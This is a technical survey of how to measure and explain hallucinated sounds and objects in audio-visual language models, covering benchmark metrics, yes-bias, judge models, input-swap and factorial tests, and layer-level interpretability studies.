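| Error to measure | Benchmark | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Invented objects in image descriptions | CHAIR or AMBER | Length of the descriptions and coverage of real objects |
| Invented sounds in audio alone | CMM, audio-only group | Questions that presuppose the sound |
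| Sounds suggested by the picture | AVHBench, questions about sound | THUD's muted clips |
| Objects suggested by the sound | AVHBench, questions about the picture | Objects that are neither seen nor heard |
| Confusion between narration and picture | SVHalluc | The same questions with the speech removed |
| Wrong timing of a sound | THUD's shifted clips | Original clips, to count false alarms |
| Wrong choice between contradictory inputs | C3PO, conflict items | A human check of a sample of the grades |

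### Calculating the false-yes rate

Many papers report precision and recall instead of the two error rates. *Recall* is usually defined as the share of present things for which the model answers "yes", and *precision* as the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. The missed-detection rate is 100% minus recall, while the false-yes rate takes one more step to calculate.

Let TP be the number of correct "yes" answers and FP the number of false ones. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so FP = TP × (1/precision − 1). The number of correct "yes" answers is recall × positives, where "positives" is the number of questions whose true answer is "yes". Dividing FP by the number of questions whose true answer is "no", the "negatives", gives

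False-yes rate = recall × (1/precision − 1) × (positives / negatives).

Suppose a model has a recall of 60% and a precision of 95% on 100 questions about present sounds and 100 about absent ones. It correctly accepts 60 present sounds and misses 40. Its false-yes rate is 0.60 × (1/0.95 − 1) × (100/100), or about 3%, so it wrongly accepts about three absent sounds. This rate depends on the ratio of present to absent sounds. With 300 present sounds and 100 absent ones, the same precision and recall would imply a false-yes rate of about 9%.

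A cautious model like this rarely reports a sound that isn't there but fails to report many real ones, so training it to answer "no" more often would probably make it less useful.

Very similar scores can indicate the opposite fault. For AVHBench's questions about sound, Chaubey and colleagues give Qwen2.5-Omni a "precision" of 94.93% and a "recall" of 59.83%. They define precision as accuracy on questions whose true answer is "yes", and recall as accuracy on questions whose true answer is "no", so the model missed about 5% of the real sounds and invented about 40% of the absent ones. A reader who applied the usual definitions would wrongly conclude that it rarely hallucinates.

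Two checks can reveal such a difference:

- **Impossible rates.** On AVHBench's matching task, Chaubey and colleagues report 9.81% precision and 99.57% recall for Qwen2.5-Omni. The formula would give a false-yes rate of about 915%, so these can't be precision and recall in the usual sense.
- **The average.** With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves. The average of 94.93% and 59.83% is 77.38%, which is exactly the accuracy reported for the questions about sound.

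When a paper reports how often a model answered "yes", readers can make a further check. On balanced questions, this share should equal the average of the recall and the false-yes rate. Kim and colleagues report 57.4% precision and 86.6% recall for an older model, PandaGPT, on the questions about sound. The formula gives a false-yes rate of 64% and a "yes" share of 75.4%, close to the reported 75.5%. For ChatBridge, on the questions about the picture, it predicts a share of 37%, but the reported figure is 77.6%, so the formula can't be trusted for that row.

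### Yes bias and combined scores

Some models answer "yes" to almost everything. In the AVHBench results, Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to every question about sound. Its accuracy was about 50%, as expected when half the correct answers are "yes", but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.9%. Random guessing gives an F1 of 50%, so a model that ignores the clip can appear clearly better than chance on F1. PandaGPT answered 61.3% of the same questions correctly, but its F1 was only about two points higher than Video-LLaMA's.

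CMM makes this bias easy to see because it scores present and absent things separately. In the audio-only group, GroundingGPT had a perception accuracy of 100% and a hallucination resistance of zero. Reka-core, a commercial model, showed the opposite bias in that group, recognising only 25% of the sounds that were present but rejecting 76% of the absent ones.

A model's bias toward answering "yes" or "no" can change between versions without much effect on its accuracy. On AVHBench's matching task, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "no" almost every time, accepting fewer than 10% of the clips in which picture and sound belonged together. Qwen3-Omni usually answered "yes", accepting 98% of those clips and 81% of the mismatched ones. Their accuracies were 54.7% and 58.5%, both close to chance. A reader who saw only the accuracies might take the difference for a small improvement in perception.

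Papers calculate "overall" accuracy on CMM differently. Both Mi and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use just two of the six groups, visual dominance and audio dominance, while Chaubey and colleagues use all six. Qwen3-Omni's answers in their tests would give an overall accuracy of 85% with six groups and 79% with two. Papers also report different scores for the same unmodified model, so a result from one paper is not a safe baseline for another.

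### Judge models

Descriptions are harder to grade automatically than yes-or-no answers, so many benchmarks use a *judge model*, a model that grades another model's output. Yang, Ho and Lee (2025) note in *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* that this is increasingly common for open-ended answers about audio. The score then depends on the judge and its instructions as well as the model being tested.

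A benchmark's scores can depend on the instructions given to the model that grades the answers. In THUD, GPT-5.4 sorts free-form answers into categories. For muted and swapped clips, Wen and colleagues told it to treat unclear answers as claims that sound and picture are synchronised, which is always wrong for those clips. Vague answers therefore count as hallucinations even if they contain no false statement. A separate category for unclear answers would avoid this.

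A model used as a judge can also share the weaknesses of the models it grades. In C3PO, a program first checks whether an answer exactly matches the reference. If it doesn't, Qwen3-Omni judges whether the two mean the same thing. Qwen3-Omni is also one of the models being compared, so it grades some of its own answers. Mukherjee and colleagues give it a narrow task, which limits any bias towards its own answers, but it would be useful to check the scores with a different judge.

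A judge's agreement with human graders gives some idea of how far to trust it. Seth and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with human graders on 200 answers and found that they agreed on 92.4% of them. That is enough to establish a rise from about 2% to 87%. It is weaker evidence for small differences, because the 7.6% disagreement rate is larger than the error rate of a model that gets 2% of answers wrong.

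Developers can test their own judge on answers that people have already labelled. The benchmark that Yang and colleagues published with *OmniHallu* has 10,000 samples, including descriptions of images, video and audio, with human labels for each claim. A judge that reads only text can't check a claim against the recording, so it depends entirely on the reference it receives. If the reference for the street clip mentions the siren but not a faint horn, such a judge may count a correct report of the horn as a hallucination.

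## Testing which input an answer came from

Picture and sound usually support the same answer, so a model's accuracy on ordinary clips can't show whether it used the sound. To find out, a tester has to change one input and check whether the answer changes.

Benchmarks differ in how many of their questions a model can answer without sound. Kim and Seo (2025), in *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, gave GPT-4o only the middle frame of each video, with no sound, and counted the questions it answered correctly in two separate runs. The share was about 76% for AVQA and 45% for MUSIC-AVQA, two benchmarks of questions about sound and vision. It was about 1% for AVSpeakerBench, which includes questions such as who speaks most quietly.

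Models can sometimes answer a question about a recording from the question's wording alone. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight audio-language models the questions from three audio benchmarks without the recordings. One question asked for the source of "the moo sound", which hints at the answer. The models kept 60–72% of their usual accuracy, partly because guessing gives about 25% accuracy on these benchmarks. On MMAU, one of the three, average accuracy was 68.6% with the recordings and 44.6% without, so the models kept about 45% of their advantage over guessing.

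### Removing, shuffling or swapping an input

The simplest test is to remove an input. *Perceptual Score* (2021) measures a model's reliance on a modality by how much accuracy the model loses without that modality. The result depends on what replaces the missing input. Foo and colleagues left the audio out entirely, but many testers play silence instead. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added irrelevant audio, including silence, to text problems that need no sound, and found that silence made the answers as unstable as synthetic noise did.

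Removing an input can also hide its contribution, because the model may compensate with another input. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, split the score a model gives each word it generates into parts from the video tokens, the audio tokens and the text. They then silenced the soundtrack and split the score again. For words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby", the audio part fell by 0.66 on average in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, but the video part rose by 0.69. The total hardly moved, so a tester who looked only at it would conclude that the sound had played no role. In two versions of MiniCPM-o, silence even raised the average score of the words the model had chosen.

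Another problem is that a missing input can't conflict with the remaining one. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) replaced soundtracks with silence and asked models to classify the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still chose the original sound for 46.6% of the clips, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for 59.2%. The models could produce these answers from the picture alone, but they may not have relied on it when the sound was present.

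Shuffling avoids the artificial silence by replacing each clip's sound or video with that of a random clip from the same collection. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, did this with MUSIC-AVQA questions that require both sound and vision. Accuracy fell much more when they shuffled the video than when they shuffled the audio. But some random replacements support the original answer and others support a different one. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that these affect the score in opposite directions and can cancel out. With yes-or-no questions, about half of the replacements may leave the correct answer unchanged.

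In a swap, the tester replaces one input with another that supports a different answer, as Wen and colleagues did for some of their altered soundtracks. The model's answer to this conflict clip shows which input it followed. Chen and colleagues made a conflict clip for each of 658 clips and asked about both the picture and the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT were about as accurate on the picture as before the swap, but identified only 1–4% of the sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 became less accurate on both, by roughly 15–25%, so each input interfered with answers about the other.

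Free descriptions of swapped clips are harder to interpret, because a model that leaves out the sound may have failed to detect it or may have detected it without mentioning it. Cascone and colleagues had nine models caption 50 such clips. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B mentioned both events in 23 captions, only the visible event in 21 and only the audible event in three. The 8-billion-parameter version of video-SALMONN 2 Pro mentioned only the visible event in 39.

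A single swap is also limited because it shows the effect of changing the sound with only one picture on screen, and that effect might be different with another picture.

### The factorial test

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) closes this gap by testing every combination of two pictures and two soundtracks. In its main example, a model is shown a cello while a trumpet plays, and it answers from the picture by describing the sound of a cello. The test has four steps.

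1. Choose a question and two clips with different correct answers. For "Is there a cello sound?", the "own" clip (o) might have a cello in both picture and sound, so the answer is "yes". The "partner" clip (x) has a trumpet in both, so the answer is "no".

2. Combine each picture with each soundtrack. This gives the two original clips and two conflict clips.

3. For each combination, read off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its answer. The *margin* is m = log p(yes) − log p(no). It is positive if the model prefers "yes" and negative if it prefers "no".

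4. Calculate how much the margin changes, on average, when only the sound changes and when only the picture changes.

In the formulas, the first subscript is for the picture and the second for the sound, so mₒₓ is the margin for the cello picture with the trumpet sound:

Audio effect = ½[(mₒₒ − mₒₓ) + (mₓₒ − mₓₓ)]

Image effect = ½[(mₒₒ − mₓₒ) + (mₒₓ − mₓₓ)]

Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|audio effect| + |image effect|)

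The *Shortcut Index* is the image's share of the total effect on the answer. It is 0.5 if the two inputs matter equally. It should ideally be one for a question about the image and zero for a question about sound, where changing the image should make no difference.

Suppose a model gives these margins:

| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello picture | mₒₒ = 3 | mₒₓ = 1 |
| Trumpet picture | mₓₒ = −1 | mₓₓ = −3 |

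The audio effect is ½[(3 − 1) + (−1 + 3)] = 2, and the image effect is ½[(3 + 1) + (1 + 3)] = 4. The index is 4 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67. The model has 100% accuracy on the two original clips. But it says "yes" to the cello picture with the trumpet sound and "no" to the trumpet picture with the cello sound, so it answers both conflict clips from the picture. The sound still moves the margin, but by less than the picture does.

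A general tendency to say "yes" does not affect the index. If every margin in the table were 2 higher, both effects would stay the same and the index would still be 0.67. But the model would then say "yes" to both conflict clips and be right about one of them. The index measures how strongly each input affects the answer, so a tester still has to count the model's actual answers.

The four margins also show whether the effect of one input depends on the other. The interaction, ½(mₒₒ − mₒₓ − mₓₒ + mₓₓ), measures this dependence and is zero in the example. For Qwen2.5-Omni, Ma and Lin found an average interaction of −0.48 and an average audio effect of 1.64. Changing the sound therefore moved the margin by an average of about 1.2 with the picture from the "yes" clip and about 2.1 with the picture from the "no" clip. Ma and Lin suggest that the margin levels off when both inputs support "yes".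 Swapping the sound with only one of the pictures would have given only one of these figures.

### Results before any corrective training

Ma and Lin took their clips from MUSIC-AVQA and grouped them by question, with two pairs of clips per question. The table gives results for 65 questions about sound and 27 about the picture. HumanOmniV2 is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with further supervised training and reinforcement learning.

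| Model | Sound questions: audio effect | Image effect | Index (ideal 0) | Picture questions: audio effect | Image effect | Index (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 1.57 | 5.01 | 0.75 |
| HumanOmniV2 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 1.86 | 4.74 | 0.72 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 0.55 | 1.36 | 7.10 | 0.80 |

On questions about sound, the picture affected the answer about as much as the sound did. The picture had a much larger effect on answers to questions about the picture, so the models' use of it did depend somewhat on the question. The sound had a similar effect on answers to both kinds of question. This suggests that asking about the sound did little to make the models rely on it more, though the comparison is rough because the questions themselves differ.

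Each index on sound questions is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. The indexes for Qwen2.5-Omni and HumanOmniV2 differ by less than that, so HumanOmniV2's extra training made no detectable difference. MiniCPM-o 2.6 seems to rely more on the picture than Qwen2.5-Omni does. Ma and Lin tested MiniCPM-o 2.6 only with a shorter prompt, which left out the instructions about analysing the inputs and formatting the answer. With that prompt, its index was 0.55, clearly above the 0.42 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

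Noise could also produce an index near 0.5. If neither input mattered, the two effects would be small random numbers of similar size, and the index would often be close to 0.5. Ma and Lin therefore shuffled which clips went with which question 1,000 times. The average effects in the shuffled data centred on zero, and the real effects were far larger than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The index was also higher on picture questions, which shows that it is not 0.5 for everything.

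The answers are consistent with the margins. HumanOmniV2 preferred the answer supported by the sound in exactly half of the conflict clips. Ma and Lin also trained their own version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which is the starting point for a later repair that uses the same kind of picture-sound combinations. This version's index was 0.56 on 128 further questions about sound. Of its full written answers to the conflict clips, 43% followed the sound and 57% followed the picture.

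Another check was less informative. The sum of the two effects varied more than sixfold across models and prompts, while the index stayed between 0.42 and 0.57. Ma and Lin take this as evidence that the index doesn't simply follow the size of the margins. But where both effects are small, noise would also pull the index towards one half.

Fang and colleagues reached a similar result for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B by another method. They estimated how much information about the model's answer came only from the video and how much only from the sound. For MUSIC-AVQA questions about sound, the two amounts were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.69. In the 3-billion-parameter version, sound contributed somewhat more, at 0.64 against 0.48. Both studies used the same benchmark, so their agreement is little evidence about clips without music.

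### Limits of the index

The result depends heavily on the kind of clip. Ma and Lin repeated the test with 104 questions from AVQA, which has clips of everyday sounds, and asked whether a given object was the main source of the sound. The index was 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.30 for HumanOmniV2, so the picture still affected the answers, but much less than the sound did. The finding that the two inputs matter about equally therefore applies to the music clips, but not to these models in general.

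The test also paired sound with still images, so it can't show how a model uses movement, such as a bow on a string or a speaker's lips. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, but a model can go wrong in many more ways when it writes a description. It may also leave out the sound altogether, as in the captions that Cascone and colleagues collected.

Ma and Lin tested only small, open models, and larger ones may behave differently. On C3PO's conflict questions with four inputs, Mukherjee and colleagues report only 4.3% accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini noticed few of the muted or swapped soundtracks in tests by Wen and colleagues, which suggests it doesn't always check the sound. Gemini's Shortcut Index is unknown. Calculating it requires the probabilities of both answers, which not every commercial interface provides.

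The order of the inputs could also matter. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image or a recording with a text that contradicted it, and changed only which came first. Models followed the image or recording 10 to 28 percentage points more often when it came after the text. On spoken commands, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the recording 42.7% of the time when it came first and 53.8% when it came second. Ma and Lin always put the image before the sound. If models also favour the later input when given an image and a sound, this order favoured the sound, and reversing it would raise the index. Running the test in both orders would show whether this happens.

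Finally, the index is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the effects. Effects of 0.2 and 0.2 give the same index as effects of 2 and 2, although the picture is ten times as influential in the second case. The index can also misrank two models on how much the picture interferes. On the AVQA clips, Qwen2.5-Omni had an image effect of 0.95 and an index of 0.29. Ma and Lin's own version had a smaller image effect, 0.85, but a higher index, 0.39, because its audio effect was about half as large. Training that makes a model more sensitive to sound can therefore lower the index without reducing the picture's influence. A tester should report both effects with the index, along with the share of conflict clips that the model answers from the sound.

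## Tracing the cause: why combining inputs produces false reports

Swapping soundtracks can show that a model reported a bark because a dog was in view, but not why the picture had that effect. Some researchers look for the cause in training, where a model may have learned to associate dogs with barks or been trained too little on sound. Others look for the layers of the network where the picture affects the model's description of the sound. The evidence about training is mostly correlational, because retraining a large model on different data is expensive. The evidence about the network is often causal, but it comes mainly from small open models.

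### Events that occur together

Birdsong often accompanies trees, so a model trained on ordinary videos may learn to expect one from the other. Leng and colleagues measured such associations by counting captions in public datasets. For two things i and j, with Sᵢ and Sⱼ as the sets of captions that mention them, the co-occurrence score is

|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| + |Sⱼ|),

added up over the relevant pairs in a clip. Suppose 1,000 captions mention birdsong, 3,000 mention trees and 800 mention both. The score is then 800 / 4,000, or 0.2. It would be 0.5 if the two always appeared together.

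Leng and colleagues asked three models (FAVOR, GroundingGPT and VideoLLaMA2) about things that were absent from a clip but often accompany something in it. False "yes" answers were more common for pairs that occur together more often in captions. This is only a correlation, and the captions came from datasets that the models may not have trained on. Things that often occur together, such as a whimper and a bark, can also be easy to confuse. All three models are old.

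Co-occurrence alone can't explain why false sounds are more common than false sights, because the score for a pair such as birdsong and trees is the same in both directions and so predicts equal error rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly denied the presence of absent objects 90% of the time when the audio contained a sound that often accompanies them. It correctly denied absent sounds only 44% of the time when the visual input contained an object that often accompanies them. Leng and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the picture because they are trained on more visual data. Co-occurrence may therefore influence which absent sound a model reports, while something else causes it to rely on the picture.

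### Sounds that the picture predicts

In most videos, the picture and sound carry much the same information, so a model that guesses a thud from seeing a fall gives nearly the same answer as one that uses the soundtrack. Training therefore barely rewards using the soundtrack. Wen and colleagues call the result a "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) similarly notes that models learn from large collections of synchronised video and sound, and finds that their answers mostly follow the picture when the soundtrack is changed.

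The direction of the errors supports this explanation. The models that Wen and colleagues tested often reported sounds that suited the picture but weren't in the audio. They seldom reported that a sound was absent when it was there. Poor audio recognition alone would probably cause both kinds of error. When models detected that a soundtrack was out of sync, they misjudged whether it was early or late about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The models ranged from 9 billion to 311 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small ones.

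These tests show that models use the shortcut, but not that redundant training data created it. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary clips and one on clips whose sound can't be predicted from the picture.

### The language prior

A language model learns from text that shoes go on feet. Leng and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge by showing VideoLLaMA2-7B a video of finger skateboarding, in which the shoes are on someone's fingers, and asking, "Did you see shoes worn on feet?" The model became more likely to answer "yes" as they blurred the video.

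Blurring had the opposite effect in a clip with a visible but silent hammer, where more blur made the model less likely to report hammering. In a third clip, with thunder but no visible lightning, adding noise to the soundtrack made the model less likely to falsely report lightning. Because these tests changed the input, they give causal evidence about the three clips, but three clips can't show how common each cause is.

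The size of the language model also matters. Leng and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an image-language model, on videos that contradict common sense. The version with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model rejected 55.0% of the false but ordinary descriptions, compared with 69.5% for the 7-billion version and 75.5% for the 72-billion version. Recognition of the unusual content also rose, from 81.0% to 89.5%, so the larger models weren't simply answering "no" more often. Size made little difference on questions about objects that often occur together, where the three versions rejected 91.5%, 88.0% and 93.5% of the absent ones. This suggests that the language prior and learned co-occurrence are partly separate causes. A larger language model may be better at using evidence that contradicts the language prior, but it may also just interpret the questions more accurately.

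The language prior can also contribute to cross-modal hallucination. If a model describes a picture by writing "A woman is walking a dog. I hear", the prior makes "barking" a likely continuation. Asking the question without any media wouldn't reveal this, because the prior has this effect only once the dog has been mentioned.

### Sound added to a vision model

Many omni-modal models start as image-language models and learn to process sound later. InternOmni, for example, extends the image-language model InternVL. Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that this order of training, or instruction data dominated by pictures, makes a model tend to describe what it sees even when the question is about sound.

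To test this, they asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the sound in each clip. For every token of its answer, they then gave the same picture, instruction and preceding words, but no sound, to Qwen2.5-VL, an image-language model that they treat as Qwen2.5-Omni's base. For 66% of the tokens that describe sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's token was also the one Qwen2.5-VL ranked most likely. For another 19%, Qwen2.5-VL ranked it second or third. The result was similar for InternOmni and InternVL, whose most likely tokens matched for 71% of audio-related tokens.

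In one clip, a helicopter flies over a city, but the soundtrack contains only a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported a "clear and distinct" helicopter, using the same words Qwen2.5-VL would have chosen. It also mentioned the child, and at that point the two models' word choices differed.

The percentages probably overstate how much the picture determined the answers. Half of the clips had their original soundtracks, so the picture often suggested the right sound. Qwen2.5-VL also received all the text Qwen2.5-Omni had generated so far, which can make the next token easy to predict without the picture. Separate figures for the mismatched clips would be more informative.

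The comparison also gives only correlational evidence about training order. A model could resemble its base because it learned sound last or because it saw far more examples with pictures. Training the same model on the same data in different orders would separate these explanations.

### Telling the causes apart

False reports may come from trouble processing sound rather than from combining inputs. Gong, Feng and colleagues found in *Probing Audio-Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models through the Lens of Audio* that most leading models struggled with very simple tasks, such as counting sounds or deciding which of two sounds is louder. A model that can't do these tasks may get a question about a video wrong even if it ignores the picture.

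The table suggests a test for each cause.

| Proposed cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence in the training data | Ask about two absent things, one that often accompanies something in the clip and one that rarely does | "Yes" only to the frequent companion |
| Redundancy between picture and sound | Mute or swap the soundtrack | The description of the sound stays the same |
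| Language prior | Replace the clip with a written list of what is visible | The text alone produces the false sound |
| Sound added late, or too few examples with sound | Give the picture to the image-language base model | The base model favours the same false words |
| Weak hearing | Play the soundtrack alone | The error remains |

One error can meet several of these conditions. If a model still reports a bark when the sound is muted, that bark may also be the base model's most likely answer, and the word "dog" alone may be enough to produce it. In that case the tests detect the same habit at different stages, and the only way to learn which change to the training would remove it is to try those changes.

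### Following the sound through the layers

Researchers use three methods to trace information inside a network. *Attention measurement* adds up the attention weights between the words a model generates and the tokens of each input. It shows which tokens the model draws on in each layer, but not what information they carry or whether that information affects the answer.

The *logit lens* takes a vector from the middle of the network, such as the vector of an audio token in layer 30, and converts it into token probabilities using the step the model normally applies after its last layer. If the most likely word is "siren", the vector probably contains information about the siren, but the model may not use that information.

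*Attention knockout* blocks a path by changing the mask M in the attention formula so that, in certain layers, the generated words give no weight to the video tokens. If the answer changes, that path affected it. This is causal evidence, though the network was not trained with the path blocked.

Selvakumar and colleagues applied all three methods to the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, using 250 clips with their original soundtracks and 250 with soundtracks unrelated to the picture. In the first six layers, audio tokens received 40–50% of the attention from the generated words. In later layers, they received almost none, while the share for video rose to 20–40%. *AccKV*, a paper on the memory use of such models, also reports that attention shifts towards video in the higher layers and doesn't strictly follow the task.

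The audio tokens still contained information about the sound. Decoded with the logit lens, they yielded words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. A judge model compared these words with reference captions of the soundtrack and gave them an average score of 61.4%. The picture can't easily explain this score, because on mismatched clips it suggests different sounds. Yet the model's own captions of the mismatched clips scored only 23% for sound. Two other models had a similar gap on mismatched clips, with 75.4% against 22.1% for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 59.9% against 34.1% for VideoLLaMA 2.1.

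The gap suggests that these models detect many sounds that they don't report, but its size means little because the two scores treat invented sounds differently. The score for decoded words measures only how many of the real sounds they cover, while the score for captions also falls when the model invents a sound. In one example that Selvakumar and colleagues gave the judge, a caption mentions a real drill, misses two other sounds, invents three and scores 25%. The three invented sounds would not lower the score of a list of decoded words.

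The judge's scores for sound agreed well with those of two graduate students, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But the students also read only the captions, so this check can't reveal errors in the references. It is better evidence for comparisons between captions than for any exact percentage.

The knockout results are the strongest evidence that the picture interferes. When the model was asked what it heard in mismatched clips, blocking its words from drawing on the audio tokens in the last layers cut its score by up to half. Blocking the video tokens there instead raised the score by roughly 50%, to near the level for matched clips. The improvement was large in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and smaller in MiniCPM-o 2.6, where the picture's effect didn't seem to be limited to the deep layers.

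So in these models, access to the picture in certain layers causes worse descriptions of sound. It is less certain that blocking the picture brings back the missing sounds, because a caption also scores higher if it just stops mentioning a helicopter sound that isn't in the audio. Counting invented and recovered sounds separately would show how much of the improvement came from removing false sounds and how much from recovering missing ones.

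### A different result for multiple-choice questions

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied the same 3-billion-parameter model and found that it barely uses pictures or sound in its last layers. They gave it multiple-choice questions from AV-SpeakerBench and examined the position where it produces its answer letter. Attention to video rose sharply at layer 31, but most of it went to a few *attention sinks*, which are tokens with unusually large vectors that attract attention whether or not their content is useful.

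Suharitdamrong and colleagues then hid the video and audio tokens from all the text tokens from layer 31 onwards. Accuracy went from 42.2% to 42.5%. Hiding tokens from one another in other layers showed that, in the middle layers, information from the clip first passed to the question tokens, and from there to the answer. The model used both picture and sound to recognise what someone said, but mainly the picture for questions it could answer from visual details.

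This weakens the attention measurements of Selvakumar and colleagues, since high attention to video in late layers may not mean that the model is using the video. But it doesn't explain their knockout results, in which blocking the video changed the captions. The two sets of results may differ because the tasks differ. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so its tokens can collect the relevant details before the model has to choose a letter. The prompt "Describe what you hear" doesn't specify any details, so the model may have to return to the clip for each new word. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that captioning may use a different route. They also used clips with their original soundtracks, so their results don't show where the model goes wrong when picture and sound conflict.

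Attention sinks may be more useful than those results suggest. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, looked for information about the sound in the video tokens. They chose clips that a model classified correctly with both inputs but wrongly from the picture alone, such as a squash match that looks like tennis. Their test has three steps:

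1. Run the model with both inputs and store the vectors of its video tokens. The answer is "squash".
2. Remove the sound and run it again. The answer changes to "tennis".
3. Repeat the run without sound, but put some of the stored vectors back. If "squash" becomes more likely, those video tokens must have contained information from the sound.

In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, restoring all 1,440 video tokens raised the probability of the original answer by 7.8 percentage points. Restoring only the 605 sinks raised it by 7.0 points, while restoring 605 random tokens raised it by 4.1. Nearly all of the sinks' effect came from the half that received relatively more attention from audio tokens. Restoring that half raised the probability by 6.6 points, and restoring the other half raised it by 0.9.

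The two findings about sinks are compatible, because video tokens can collect information about the sound in earlier layers and pass it on. Hiding them after that makes no difference. Blocking these tokens removes some information about the sound as well as visual information, so the improvement that Selvakumar and colleagues found is the net effect of losing both.

Jung and colleagues also describe an error that starts with the sound. A model recognised zebras in the picture but mistook their braying for a dog, and its caption mentioned the zebras and a dog barking in the background. The picture contained the evidence needed to correct the mistake, but the model did not use it. Models attended more to the sinks that hold information from only one modality when they generated such false objects than when they generated correct ones. This comparison covers 70 objects of each kind and is correlational,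 though a decoding method that shifts attention towards the other sinks did reduce hallucination.

Two studies of VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV place the problem at a later stage, when the model settles on an answer. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* used the logit lens and switched off individual attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer. It found 21 heads in layers 15–18 that help resolve conflicts, but the model settled on its answer only around layer 25. The study interprets this as the network detecting the conflict and a learned prior then overriding it. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* tested whether three differently trained versions of the model could judge if picture and sound matched. The versions differed substantially in how often they answered "yes" or "no", but all three scored near chance. The differences in training evidently changed how often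 the model gave each answer without improving its comparison of the inputs.

Most of these layer-by-layer results come from models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models make similar errors on muted and swapped clips, but the mechanism behind them could be different. Knockouts require access to a model's internal calculations, so outside researchers can't run them on Gemini.

### Where the words for sounds come from

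In most of the models they could assess, Cascone and colleagues found little sign that the picture influenced the correct words for sounds, although one might expect such an influence if the picture suppresses the sound. They used 50 clips with swapped soundtracks and applied their method of splitting each word's score by input to words for the event that was audible but not visible. The table gives the average split for the six models that produced at least five such words.

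| Model | Words for the heard event | Part from video | Part from audio | Captions that mention the heard event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 43 | 0.00 | 5.90 | 28 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 35 | 0.09 | 5.04 | 26 of 50 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 26 | −0.49 | 7.65 | 16 of 50 |
| Ola-7B | 39 | −0.04 | 4.46 | 27 of 46 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 42 | −0.17 | 5.94 | 30 of 48 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 20 | 10.40 | 16.94 | 14 of 50 |

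The scales differ between models, so only the two parts within a row can be compared. In five of the six models, the video contributed almost nothing to these words or slightly counted against them. The other three models, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and two versions of video-SALMONN 2 Pro, each mentioned the heard event in only two or three captions.

This is consistent with the evidence of interference, because the method can trace only words that appear in the caption, not a siren that the model never mentions. Together, the two studies suggest that the picture mainly affects whether a model mentions a sound. When the model does mention it, the word usually comes from the audio tokens.

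In most models, words for the visible event came almost entirely from the video. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for example, video contributed 8.32 and audio 0.19. Some of these words may describe sounds that the picture only suggests, such as crying when a baby is visible but silent. The averages combine these words with correct names for visible things, so they don't measure hallucinated sounds separately.

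Cascone and colleagues' method measures how much each group of tokens supports a word, but not what would happen without those tokens. It keeps the attention weights fixed and credits the token that the model reads from, even if the information originally came from elsewhere. To check causation, they compared the results with runs in which they silenced the sound or blacked out the video. For 77–91% of words in seven models, the modality with the larger measured contribution also had the larger effect when removed. The figure was only 57% in MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 68% in Ola-7B.

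### Modality misrouting

Mi and colleagues describe the problem without reference to particular layers. They use the term *modality misrouting* for cases where a model answers correctly from the designated modality alone but wrongly when given both inputs. This definition excludes errors caused by poor audio perception alone. The model can extract the right answer but doesn't give it, which fits the finding that audio tokens contain information about sounds missing from the caption.

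Misrouting is a causal diagnosis in a limited sense. Removing the competing input changed the answer, so that input affected it. But the test doesn't identify the step at which the input had its effect, and it includes only answers that were initially wrong. Removing an input can also make correct answers wrong.

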